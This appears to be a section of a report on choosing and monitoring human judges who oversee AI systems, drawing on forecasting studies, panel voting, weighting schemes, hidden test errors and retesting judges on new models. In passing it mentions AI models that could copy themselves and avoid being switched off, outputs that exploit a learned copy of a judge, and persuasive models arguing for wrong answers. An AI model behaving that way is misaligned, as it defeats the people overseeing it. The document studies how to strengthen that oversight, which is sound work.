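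| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved. If a single surprise explains them all, the evidence is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is what each outcome provides alone. The true figure is probably between these two estimates.

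The experts lost this advantage on questions about climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

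A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So a short-run record can identify people with poor judgement, even if it can't rank the good ones. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and always predicting no change does very well on those. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

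The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risk were all close to zero. This is the most important result for choosing overseers, because a developer who picked people by their records would still have had to choose between conflicting views about 2100. The result doesn't show that short-run accuracy fails to predict long-run accuracy, since nobody yet knows whose long-run forecasts are right. The correlations may also be weak partly because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill and the participants were already a select group.

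More questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to measure how well short-run accuracy predicts accuracy on these questions and on others that resolve in 2050. Some answers will be more informative than others. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1.

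A newer panel run by the institute suggests that the groups' leanings can change with the question. The panel predicted when AI systems would outperform a 2024 group of superforecasters at forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The superforecasters expected the fastest progress on this question, although they had expected the slowest on the four outcomes above. Treating either group as the cautious one and correcting all its forecasts in the same direction would therefore be risky.

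### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts' short-term and long-term calibration had a correlation of 0.53, which gives some hope that short-term forecasts can help identify people whose long-term judgement is good. At that correlation, if two experts were picked at random, the one who was better calibrated in the short term would also be better calibrated in the long term about 68% of the time. But most of the study's forecasts covered no more than five years.

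Tetlock and colleagues later scored the same project's long-range forecasts, which 13 people made in 1988 and 34 more made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change. The researchers classed people who had studied the subject professionally as specialists. In the table, an alarm is a forecast above 50%, and the (undoubled) Brier scores are averages over all three periods.

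| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| False alarms as a share of alarms, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| False alarms as a share of alarms, border changes | 24% | 27% |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate and raised fewer false alarms. They even beat a method that always predicted the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no clear difference, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that specialists scored 0.97 for discrimination on nuclear weapons at 25 years, compared with 0.89 for others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It adds that the questions may have been easy.

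The study shows that some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. But only three countries' nuclear status changed (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' advantage rests largely on how they rated those three. The statistical tests treated forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years as separate results, although they often concerned the same country and the same events. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being accurate, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. Nobody could have used these results to choose experts in 1997. An AI developer today can't tell whether forecasting AI risk will turn out to be more like forecasting nuclear proliferation or border changes.

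Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many older predictions were too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, the government agency that measured the quantity stops doing so. Anyone who records judges' long-term predictions should therefore specify how to score them and what to use if the original data source disappears.

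### Irreversible outcomes

With an irreversible outcome, even unlimited patience may not help. The median expert on AI in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Suppose humanity survives. The superforecasters thought this 99.62% likely and the experts thought it 97% likely, so survival would be evidence for the superforecasters by a factor of:

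0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

Someone who considered the two estimates equally credible in 2022 would, if AI had not caused human extinction 78 years later, give the superforecasters' estimate a 50.7% chance of being the better one. Evidence of 20 to 1 in their favour would require more than 110 independent worlds like ours, all of which survived. If AI did cause extinction, the evidence would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use it to decide whose judgement to trust.

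Even when a disaster leaves survivors, they may learn too late whose forecasts were better. In 1997, the proliferation specialists in Tetlock's study gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and 11% within 25 years. The others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. A country that had chosen its advisers by their scores in peaceful years would have discovered this only after the war.

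### Early indicators

If nobody can check the final outcome, testers can look for earlier signs of it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose groups of early-warning questions that each relate strongly to the long-run outcome but only weakly to one another. For example, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs for a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by 2040. However, the link between a sign and the outcome may be only an informed hunch, because researchers can't measure it until they have seen the outcome, preferably many times.

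In a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the results in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand one another's arguments. They expected the best short-term question to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25.

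One of the best questions was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that this conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. If their numbers are coherent, reaching 2030 without such a conclusion would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

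These figures come from people's predictions about how they would change their minds, and their reactions to a real event might be stronger. Measures of AI progress can't settle the matter, and someone who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores could belong to either group, because both expected AI systems to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave a 90% chance and the worried group 88%). They disagreed mainly about what would follow and when. On a broader definition of an AI disaster, which included the death of half the population, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of one over the next 1,000 years and the worried group gave 40%.

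Early indicators may still be useful for choosing people to judge narrower questions. If a developer wants to find people who can predict whether a safety measure will fail, it can ask candidates to predict failures over the next few months and score their answers. A good score is weaker evidence of good judgement on questions that are less like the ones tested.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they could provide more evidence about who sees risks coming. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their forecasts as if some near misses had happened. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. It shrank slightly, but didn't disappear, when they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers. Counting the failed attempts at independence in Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan as successes made little difference to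 the comparison of forecasts about borders.

The specialists' record on nuclear proliferation therefore doesn't seem to be due to luck in how events turned out. But the researchers and their colleagues picked the alternatives informally, and they considered only the Iranian bomb at least moderately plausible. With a different list, they might have reached a different conclusion, as the imaginary nuclear war shows.

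People also disagree about what counts as a near miss, in line with their theories. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile counted many more occasions on which the Cold War had nearly become a nuclear war (the correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and the number of close calls counted was −0.79). They also gave higher estimates of future nuclear war. If a tester decides which events were close calls, a forecaster's score will therefore mostly measure agreement with the tester's view of deterrence.

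A developer could reduce this problem by defining near misses before anyone forecasts them. A near miss might be any forbidden action by an AI agent that the first safeguard missed and the second stopped. Two people with different theories could count these from the same logs. Judges who predicted the count well would show that they understood the safeguards, though they might still misjudge the risk of both failing together.

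### Simulated disasters and hidden past cases

Testers can set the probability of a disaster in a simulation. Suppose they build a simulated power grid that collapses in 0.5% of runs. They can confirm that figure by running the simulation 10,000 times, show candidates how the grid works, and compare each candidate's estimate with 0.5%. They don't have to wait for a collapse, and nobody gets hurt. Karger and colleagues propose using simulated worlds to train forecasters, but report no results. Participants would practise judging probabilities below 1% and distinguishing stable systems, which correct their own errors, from unstable ones, which can quickly run out of control.

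A simulation deals with all three difficulties, but only by testing candidates on situations its designers invented. If the designers believe that dangerous AI systems give some warning before they misbehave, their simulated systems will probably give warnings too. Candidates who learn to look for warnings, or who already shared the designers' belief, will score well. The test would then measure skill in the designers' world, and nobody has been able to check how closely that world resembles the real one.

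A tester could collect what people knew before a historical disaster, and before similar situations that ended well, remove names and other identifying details, and ask candidates to estimate the risk. But people who know the field will recognise the cases. If a file still mentions that a country's larger neighbour and rival tested a nuclear device in 1974, most specialists will realise that the neighbour is India and the country is Pakistan, and they will know what happened next. Removing more details makes the case harder to recognise but also takes away evidence that a skilled judge would use. Less famous cases are better, and testers could ask candidates after each one whether they recognised it. Candidates would also have to work without a chatbot, which may have been trained on accounts of the cases.

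Testing people on past cases with the outcomes hidden doesn't solve the problem of rarity, because there have been few large disasters and none has caused human extinction. For AI systems, developers could use old internal reports on models whose faults came to light later. These cases would be closer to the work of overseeing AI, but they would cover only faults that somebody eventually found.

### Agreement with peers

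Karger and colleagues also recommend reciprocal scoring. They would pair every question about the distant future with one about what other good forecasters will say. They argue that these scores should be trusted only once they have proved useful, for example by predicting objective outcomes or reducing random variation in estimates. On short-term questions, forecasters who are better at predicting others' answers also seem to be more accurate, but nobody has been able to check whether this holds for long-term questions.

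In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so it doesn't necessarily show that the best forecasters think the risks are low. Suppose the typical answer to a question is 1%. Leo answers 0.5% and assumes that everyone agrees with him. Kira answers 20% and guesses that others will say 10%. Leo's guess is off by half a percentage point and Kira's is off by nine, even though only Kira allowed for disagreement.

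The people most worried about AI seem to have overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. That could be a sign of poor judgement in general, or merely of having an unusual opinion. Testers could partly separate these explanations by comparing people who gave the same risk estimate. If those who better predicted others' forecasts were also more accurate on short-term questions, the score for predicting others would be measuring something besides their opinion about the risk. That still wouldn't show that their shared risk estimate was correct.

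### From questions with answers to questions without them

All these substitutes rely on extrapolating from questions that testers can check to questions they can't. Testers could judge how far to trust this extrapolation by measuring how much people's rankings change as the questions get harder, the subject less familiar or the outcome more distant.

People's scores on easy questions can be a poor guide to their scores on hard ones, even if each level of difficulty is a good guide to the next. Suppose testers arrange questions in five levels of difficulty, and the correlation between people's scores on neighbouring levels is always 0.7. If each level depends only on the one below it, the correlation between the first level and the fifth is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Of two judges, the one who did better on the easiest questions would do better on the hardest only about 58% of the time. Testers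 should therefore directly compare people's scores on the easiest level with their scores on the hardest level that can be checked. They would still have to assume that the next step, to questions nobody has been able to mark, is no larger than the ones they have measured. They would need a similar assumption about an error rate such as ε, which may be quite different on those questions.

Even if a good track record does carry over to longer-range forecasts, it sometimes wouldn't help. Tetlock and colleagues asked whether the proliferation specialists' good record should give more weight to their forecasts for the next century. The specialists gave a 29% chance of nuclear war within 50 years and 40% within 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%. Since the two groups nearly agreed, knowing which had the better record couldn't make the estimate more precise.

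One thing testers can check without any outcome is whether a person's forecasts for different periods fit together. If the risk in one period is f and stays constant, the risk over T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A steady risk of 1% per year adds up to about 63% over a century. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance within 5 years should, if the risk is steady, give it 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. In Tetlock's study, the proliferation specialists' forecasts came closest to this pattern, and they were the more accurate group. This evidence comes from a single small group. A person may also have good reason to think that a risk is rising or falling, and testers could ask for that reason before marking answers that don't fit the pattern as mistakes.

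### Inaction as a fallback

If nobody can establish which judge is right, a developer may be able to avoid depending on the answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell write that they believe inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety. An AI system that recognises a question on which people disagree can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. If a decision might be catastrophic, people can delay it and gather more data. Irving and Askell accept that inaction may not be the best choice, but hope it is safe because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

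They also give an example where it fails. A driver whose brakes have stopped working must steer left or right around an obstacle, and has no time to find out which is better. AI developers could face similar choices. If a system already in use starts to behave strangely, leaving it running is a risk, but switching it off could also do harm if hospitals or power companies depend on it. A developer that postpones a release can't make its competitors postpone theirs. In such cases, someone has to act on an unvalidated judgement.

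When a decision can be delayed, the value of waiting depends on the probabilities in dispute. Suppose a faulty release would do £10 billion of harm, and a month of further testing would cost £50 million and have an even chance of finding the fault. Kira puts the chance of a fault at 3%, so she expects the month to prevent £150 million of harm and would wait. Leo puts it at 0.4%, so he expects the month to prevent £20 million of harm and would release the system. If the fault would instead do £100 billion of harm, they would expect to prevent £1.5 billion and £200 million respectively, so both would wait and the developer wouldn't need to know which of them is the better judge.

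This works only if the extra month has a real chance of revealing something. Another month without incident would do little to settle a dispute over whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, and a developer that waited for certainty might wait for ever. Karger and colleagues warn that the questions that matter most to policy can take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act on the answer.

They expect the most useful people to be those who revise short-term forecasts quickly and guide small policy changes in time, rather than those with a grand vision of the distant future. That would make selection much easier, because testers can check short-term forecasts. An AI developer could follow this approach by releasing a system to a few users first, asking its judges what will go wrong in the next month, and expanding access only while their predictions prove accurate. But the developer would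 have to be able to withdraw the system at every stage, which is impossible once the model's weights have leaked or been published.

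## Combining, amplifying and re-testing the chosen judges

A developer that has found good judges still has to decide how to use them. It could have several people check the same output, give each person a different part of the question, or base thousands of further verdicts on one person's. Each arrangement handles some of the judges' weaknesses well and others badly, so the choice affects whom to hire.

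### Panels and votes

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. This is the chance that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and all make the same errors, the majority is also right only 80% of the time, and four of the judges add nothing. Most real panels probably fall between this case and one where the judges' errors are independent. Suppose a shared misconception makes everybody wrong on 10% of questions, and each judge is also wrong independently on about 11% of the rest. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right about 89% of the time, and adding more judges could not raise that above 90%. When filling a panel, a developer should therefore compare which trial items the candidates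 missed as well as how many.

Majority vote isn't always the best rule for catching errors. Suppose each of five independent judges flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of good ones.

| Rule for flagging an output | Wrong outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 80% | 5% |
| At least one of the five | Over 99.9% | 23% |
| At least two of the five | 99.3% | 2.3% |
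| At least three of the five | 94% | 0.1% |

Requiring flags from two judges misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms than relying on one judge. Requiring only one flag might suit a decision about releasing a dangerous system, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

Giving judges equal votes can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. If Ana, Ben and Cara are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would be right about 88% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone. If each judge is also equally likely to get true and false claims wrong, the best weight for someone with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). That gives Ana 2.20, Ben 1.39 and Cara 0.41, so Ben and Cara together can't outvote Ana. If Cara were as accurate as Ben, the two of them could outvote Ana, and the panel would be right about 93% of the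 time.

Judges should record a private verdict before they talk to one another. Discussion helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, but it can also make people copy a colleague's mistake. A developer can later use the private verdicts to check whether discussion made the panel more accurate or only more unanimous.

### Small elite crowds against large ones

In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared superforecasters with much larger groups of ordinary forecasters on 136 questions from the project's last season. Some forecasters gave probabilities and could share information with a team, while others traded alone in a prediction market. The table shows the accuracy of each group's combined forecast on the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better.

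| | Superforecasters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, simple average | 0.166 (139 people) | 0.228 (430 people) |
| Teams, weighted average | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| Prediction market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |

The weighted average favoured recent forecasts and gave the most accurate person 13 to 16 times as much weight as a typical one. It also moved the result away from 50%, using this formula:

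pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is 1.5, an average forecast of 70% becomes 78%. This can help because each person usually has only part of the evidence, which makes the average too cautious. But choosing the right people mattered more than the formula, since the superforecasters' simple average beat the others' weighted average. Even just two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, scored 0.176.

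The researchers didn't assign people to the elite group at random, and many superforecasters had already spent a season or more in elite teams. But teamwork during the season can't explain the whole lead, because superforecasters were also ahead in the market, where everyone worked alone. The two groups were about equally well calibrated in the team comparison, so the superforecasters' advantage again came from discrimination.

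A crude measure of skill may be enough to pick a better crowd. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, ranked 61,635 players of a fantasy football game by their results in earlier seasons. For the whole crowd and for smaller groups of top-ranked players, they took each week's most popular choice of captain, the footballer whose points count double. The whole crowd's choices earned about 280 points over the season, while those of every group made up of the top 10,000 or fewer earned more than 300. Past results explained only about a fifth of the variation in players' scores, and much of the rest may have been luck.

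Goldstein and colleagues also show why adding judges can make a majority vote less accurate. In their model, the best judge is right 80% of the time, the 60th-best 59% of the time and the 100th-best about 54%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is most accurate with the best 61 judges. Each judge added after that is still right more than half the time, but their votes add more noise than information, and a majority vote among thousands is less accurate than the best judge alone. Weighting votes by accuracy would avoid this, if the developer knew how accurate each judge was.

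### Weights based on performance

One way to set weights is to use contribution scores, which measure how much each person improves a group's accuracy. Budescu and Chen devised these scores in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) and calculated them from past questions. They gave no weight to anyone with a negative score and weighted everyone else in proportion to their scores. The table shows the results for 420 volunteers who had each answered at least 10 of 104 questions about current events. Perfect accuracy would score 100, and answering 50% every time would score 75.

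| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights based on contribution | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, helpful members only | 86.5 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 83.7 |
| Weights based on each person's own accuracy | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed about 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score, but only 7% with a logarithmic score. Weighting people by their own accuracy did worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters' answers are usually highly correlated, so on many questions nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly, and individual scores do little to distinguish them. Contribution is highest for people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong.

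In a second test, on professional economists' forecasts of European inflation, the method worked best with only the six top contributors. They scored 62.6, compared with 57.9 for all the economists and 57.2 for giving every range of inflation the same chance. But the researchers chose the number six after seeing the results, so another panel might need a different number. On economic growth, no weighting beat giving every range the same chance, presumably because the economists knew too little. About 41% of the economists improved the forecasts on one subject but not the other, so a developer should calculate separate weights for each kind of work.

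Contribution weights need a history of questions with known outcomes. Roger Cooke's classical model uses a set of test questions instead, and risk analysts have applied this kind of weighting to volcanoes and nuclear power. For each quantity, experts typically give three figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert gets a high weight if the true values fall inside the stated ranges about as often as they should and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Someone who says that between 0% and 100% of an AI agent's programs are faulty can't be wrong, but gets little weight. Experts who do badly on the test questions may get none.

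Any set of weights looks good on the questions used to set it, so the weighted forecast should be scored on different ones. According to Budescu and Chen, comparisons by Clemen in 2008 and by Lin and Cheng in 2009 found that Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best single expert. They also cite Soll and Larrick's objection that such methods tend to put too much weight on a few people, which can produce extreme forecasts. Relying too heavily on a few people does the most harm when the test questions differ from the real ones, as they would if a developer tested judges on mathematics and then asked them about scheming. A different test or scoring rule can also change the weights.

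Short tests make the problem worse. Suppose an overconfident expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. On a ten-question test, the expert still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more ranges right and looking well calibrated.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions need more knowledge than any one judge has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. Suppose an AI system has to say which of four kinds of disease a patient has. The developer picks one of four specialists at random, perhaps the cardiologist, and asks whether this is a heart disease. A yes gives the developer the full answer, while a no only rules out one of the four options.

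These partial verdicts are enough to estimate how often the AI system is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, and there is a 1 in 3 chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out. So if specialists rule out 5% of the system's answers, it must be wrong about 15% of the time. In general, with K options and a share q of answers that survive:

Accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

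Here that is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. The estimate is less precise than one based on full answers. To match the precision of one full answer, a developer needs this many partial verdicts, where A is the system's accuracy:

1 + (K − 2) / A

That is about 3.4 in the example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the figure is 71, so the method works best with few options and a fairly accurate system. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the partial verdicts with a small number of full answers, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise.

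On a set of medical abstracts, partial verdicts gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. On 496 Japanese financial reports in 16 categories, the figures were 10.8% and 19.4%. In both tests, the researchers generated the verdicts from the correct answers instead of asking specialists, so the results show that the formula works when specialists make no mistakes.

Specialists' mistakes could distort the estimate considerably. If they fail to recognise 10% of the cases in their own field, the system in the example will appear to be right about 77% of the time instead of 85%. Accepting the system's wrong answers is more dangerous. If specialists accept half of the wrong answers that fall in their field, its accuracy will appear to be about 92%. Candidates for this job therefore need a trial with many borderline cases, including some that the AI system wrongly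 argues belong to their field.

The method also needs a fixed list of options, with someone responsible for each. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions can be put in this form. For example, engineers looking for a bug can each confirm that it isn't in their part of the product. It is harder to see how anyone would list the possible flaws in an argument that an AI system is safe.

### Predicting a trusted person's judgement

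A developer might have one excellent judge and more questions than that person can answer. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 experiment, inspired by research on amplification, in which forecasters tried to predict what a trusted person would conclude. That person was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books.

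1. Van Nostrand chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded how accurate she expected to find it.
2. Nineteen forecasters, mostly people with an interest in forecasting, predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research. They earned more if they predicted her answer better than the group's average did.
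3. The organisers picked eight of the claims at random, and she spent six hours checking them. She could read the forecasters' evidence, but not their opinions or numbers.
4. After reaching her conclusions, she saw all the predictions and could change her mind. She never did.

The forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. This could make the method useful on a large scale. Forecasters could predict her verdicts on 100 or 1,000 claims while she still checked only eight, although the reward for each checked claim would have to rise.

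The forecasters' average prediction had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. This is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. Paid online workers did about as badly, though they had less time and didn't know whose opinion they were predicting.

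The 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the organisers' time. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, puts the return on each unit of money or time at 72% to 73% of the return from paying her. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 87% as much information as her own research did. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have been much cheaper, though the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters.

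These results come from eight claims and one researcher, and forecasters had predicted her judgements poorly in two smaller trials. She had also read the forecasters' evidence before deciding, which may have moved her towards their predictions. The organisers tested her consistency by having her spend three more hours on each of two claims and reconsider the others a week later, and her answers hardly changed. This is evidence that her judgements were reliable, but nobody checked them against an independent answer key. The calculation of the forecasters' value assumed that she was unbiased.

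*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the example of an investor who rejects 99 companies in 100. Forecasters who always predict a rejection will be right 99% of the time, but will miss the one investment that earns most of the money. Similarly, forecasters could predict that a judge will approve every AI output. A developer would have to pay them according to how well they predict the rare rejections, and make sure the judge checks enough of the outputs he or she would reject.

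### An AI model that predicts the judge

Developers can train an AI model to do the forecasters' job of predicting the judge's verdicts. They collect thousands of verdicts, train the model on most of them, and test it on the rest. The model can then rate millions of outputs without the judge's involvement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works this way, except that the model predicts the preferences of many raters instead of one judge.

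If a judge's errors are random, a model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn the general pattern and make fewer errors than the judge. But it will also learn any error the judge makes consistently. Suppose a judge tends to pass reports with many citations, whether or not the citations support the claims, and 5% of the verdicts are wrong as a result. If the judge gives 500 verdicts a week, 25 of them will be wrong for this reason. A perfect copy that rates a million outputs will make the same mistake 50,000 times. Testing the model on verdicts held back from training won't reveal the problem, because those verdicts contain the same mistakes.

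Human forecasters copy errors for a similar reason. If Van Nostrand had habitually overrated well-written claims, forecasters would have earned the most by predicting that she would. A reader commenting on the experiment pointed out that anyone who thought her biased could not earn a reward for saying so. The organisers suggest asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction. Someone who predicts the judge accurately but still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't.

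An AI copy can also add errors. A system in training may produce outputs that the copy approves but the real judge would reject, and training will then reward them. To find these, developers can send the judge a random sample of the outputs that the copy approved. To find the judge's own errors, they need other reviewers, such as a team of specialists who have several days for each item. A judge whose verdicts will guide millions of other verdicts should therefore pass a much stricter test of systematic error than one member of a panel.

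### Checking judges at work

Judges can get worse after they are hired. To detect this, a developer can mix unmarked outputs with known answers into the judges' ordinary work. For example, a judge who used to catch 90% of errors might see 40 of these hidden errors a month, and the developer might investigate anyone who misses eight or more.

| Judge's real catch rate | Chance of an investigation that month |
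|---|---|
| 90%, as before | 4% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 94% |

A 4% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to about 40% over a year, so the developer shouldn't drop a judge after one bad month. If judges who fail get a second set of 40 errors, and the developer drops only those who miss eight or more again, a judge who hasn't declined has about a 2% chance of being dropped in a year. A judge who has fallen to catching 70% of errors has about an 89% chance of being dropped at the first monthly check. Judges who have fallen to 80% will often stay on for several months, and finding them sooner would take more hidden errors.

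Hidden items have to look like the other outputs. As in the trial, extra errors may also make judges more alert than usual. If a judge sees 1,600 outputs a month and 1% contain real errors, adding 40 planted errors more than triples the total. Planting fewer would be more realistic, but the developer would then have to combine results from several months or several judges before drawing any conclusion.

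The items also become less useful over time, because judges remember them or describe them to colleagues, and they may end up in an AI model's training data. Most items should therefore come from the current system's recent mistakes. A few older items, kept secret, are still useful for comparing this year's judges with last year's.

Tired judges should catch a smaller share of errors late in a shift, or give less consistent verdicts when they see the same output again. Faster verdicts are a weaker sign of fatigue, because people also speed up as they gain experience. In its plans for auditing AI agents, AISI expects automatic filters to check first and people to confirm any action with serious consequences. Errors would then make up more of what people see, which may help them stay alert, but they would never see the errors that the filters miss.

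Growing deference is harder to recognise, because a judge should agree with an AI system more often as the system improves. AISI proposes comparing how much people rely on an AI assistant with how much they should rely on it, given its accuracy. One practical measure is how often a judge abandons a correct first verdict after seeing a wrong answer from the system. If that figure rises from 20% in January to 50% in June, the judge is deferring too much, even if the system has improved.

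Developers should decide in advance on the rules for dropping a judge and base them only on items with known answers. Otherwise a manager could remove somebody for disagreeing with colleagues or for delaying a release. It would be safer for people outside the product team to run the checks. A judge who fails and then passes may have been unlucky the first time, since extreme scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average.

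### When the AI system changes

A new model can lower a judge's catch rate in the same way that training on the judge's verdicts can, by making more of the kinds of error the judge misses. For example, a judge who catches 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones would catch a smaller share overall if a larger share of the new model's errors were subtle.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
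| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 100 | 50 |
| Share of errors that are subtle | 20% | 80% |
| Judge's catch rate | 84% | 51% |
| Errors that get past the judge | 16 | About 25 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but the judge misses more of them. A more persuasive model could also lower both catch rates, and a better-informed one would remove any advantage the judge had from private knowledge.

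Developers should therefore retest their judges on each new model's errors before that model goes into use. They could also instruct the model to argue for wrong answers as convincingly as it can. A judge who fails is unsafe to rely on, but a pass is less conclusive, because the model may not have tried its hardest. Weights from an old test may also no longer be right, because the judge who contributed most when errors were obvious may contribute least when they are subtle.

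### From 1,000 applicants to a panel

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them are strong candidates who would catch at least 90% of the current system's errors with few false alarms. The developer doesn't know which applicants are strong. The pass rates below are invented, and real ones could be very different.

| Stage | Pass rate, strong | Pass rate, others | Strong left | Others left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
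| Check of identity, qualifications and interests | 80% | 40% | 80 | 360 |
| Short supervised reasoning test | 90% | 50% | 72 | 180 |
| Two months of forecasts about the developer's own work | 75% | 40% | 54 | 72 |
| Week-long trial on AI outputs | 85% | 10% | 46 | 7 |
| Conversations with a misleading AI system | 80% | 40% | 37 | 3 |
| Three months' probation with hidden errors | 90% | 50% | 33 | 1 |

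Each stage removes some people and overlooks others:

- The first check removes people with false qualifications or obvious conflicts of interest. It can't detect poor judgement in a qualified person.
- The reasoning test removes people who struggle with probability and logic, but says little about their knowledge of the subject.
- The forecasts remove careless and badly calibrated people. Someone can pass without being able to find the fault in a finished piece of work.
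- The trial removes people who miss known kinds of error. It can't include errors that nobody has found.
- The conversations remove people who believe whatever they hear, and people who never change their minds. They can't show how anyone would cope with a more persuasive system.
- Probation removes people whose attention fades or who hand the work to somebody else. It can't show who would stay honest if a verdict threatened an important release.

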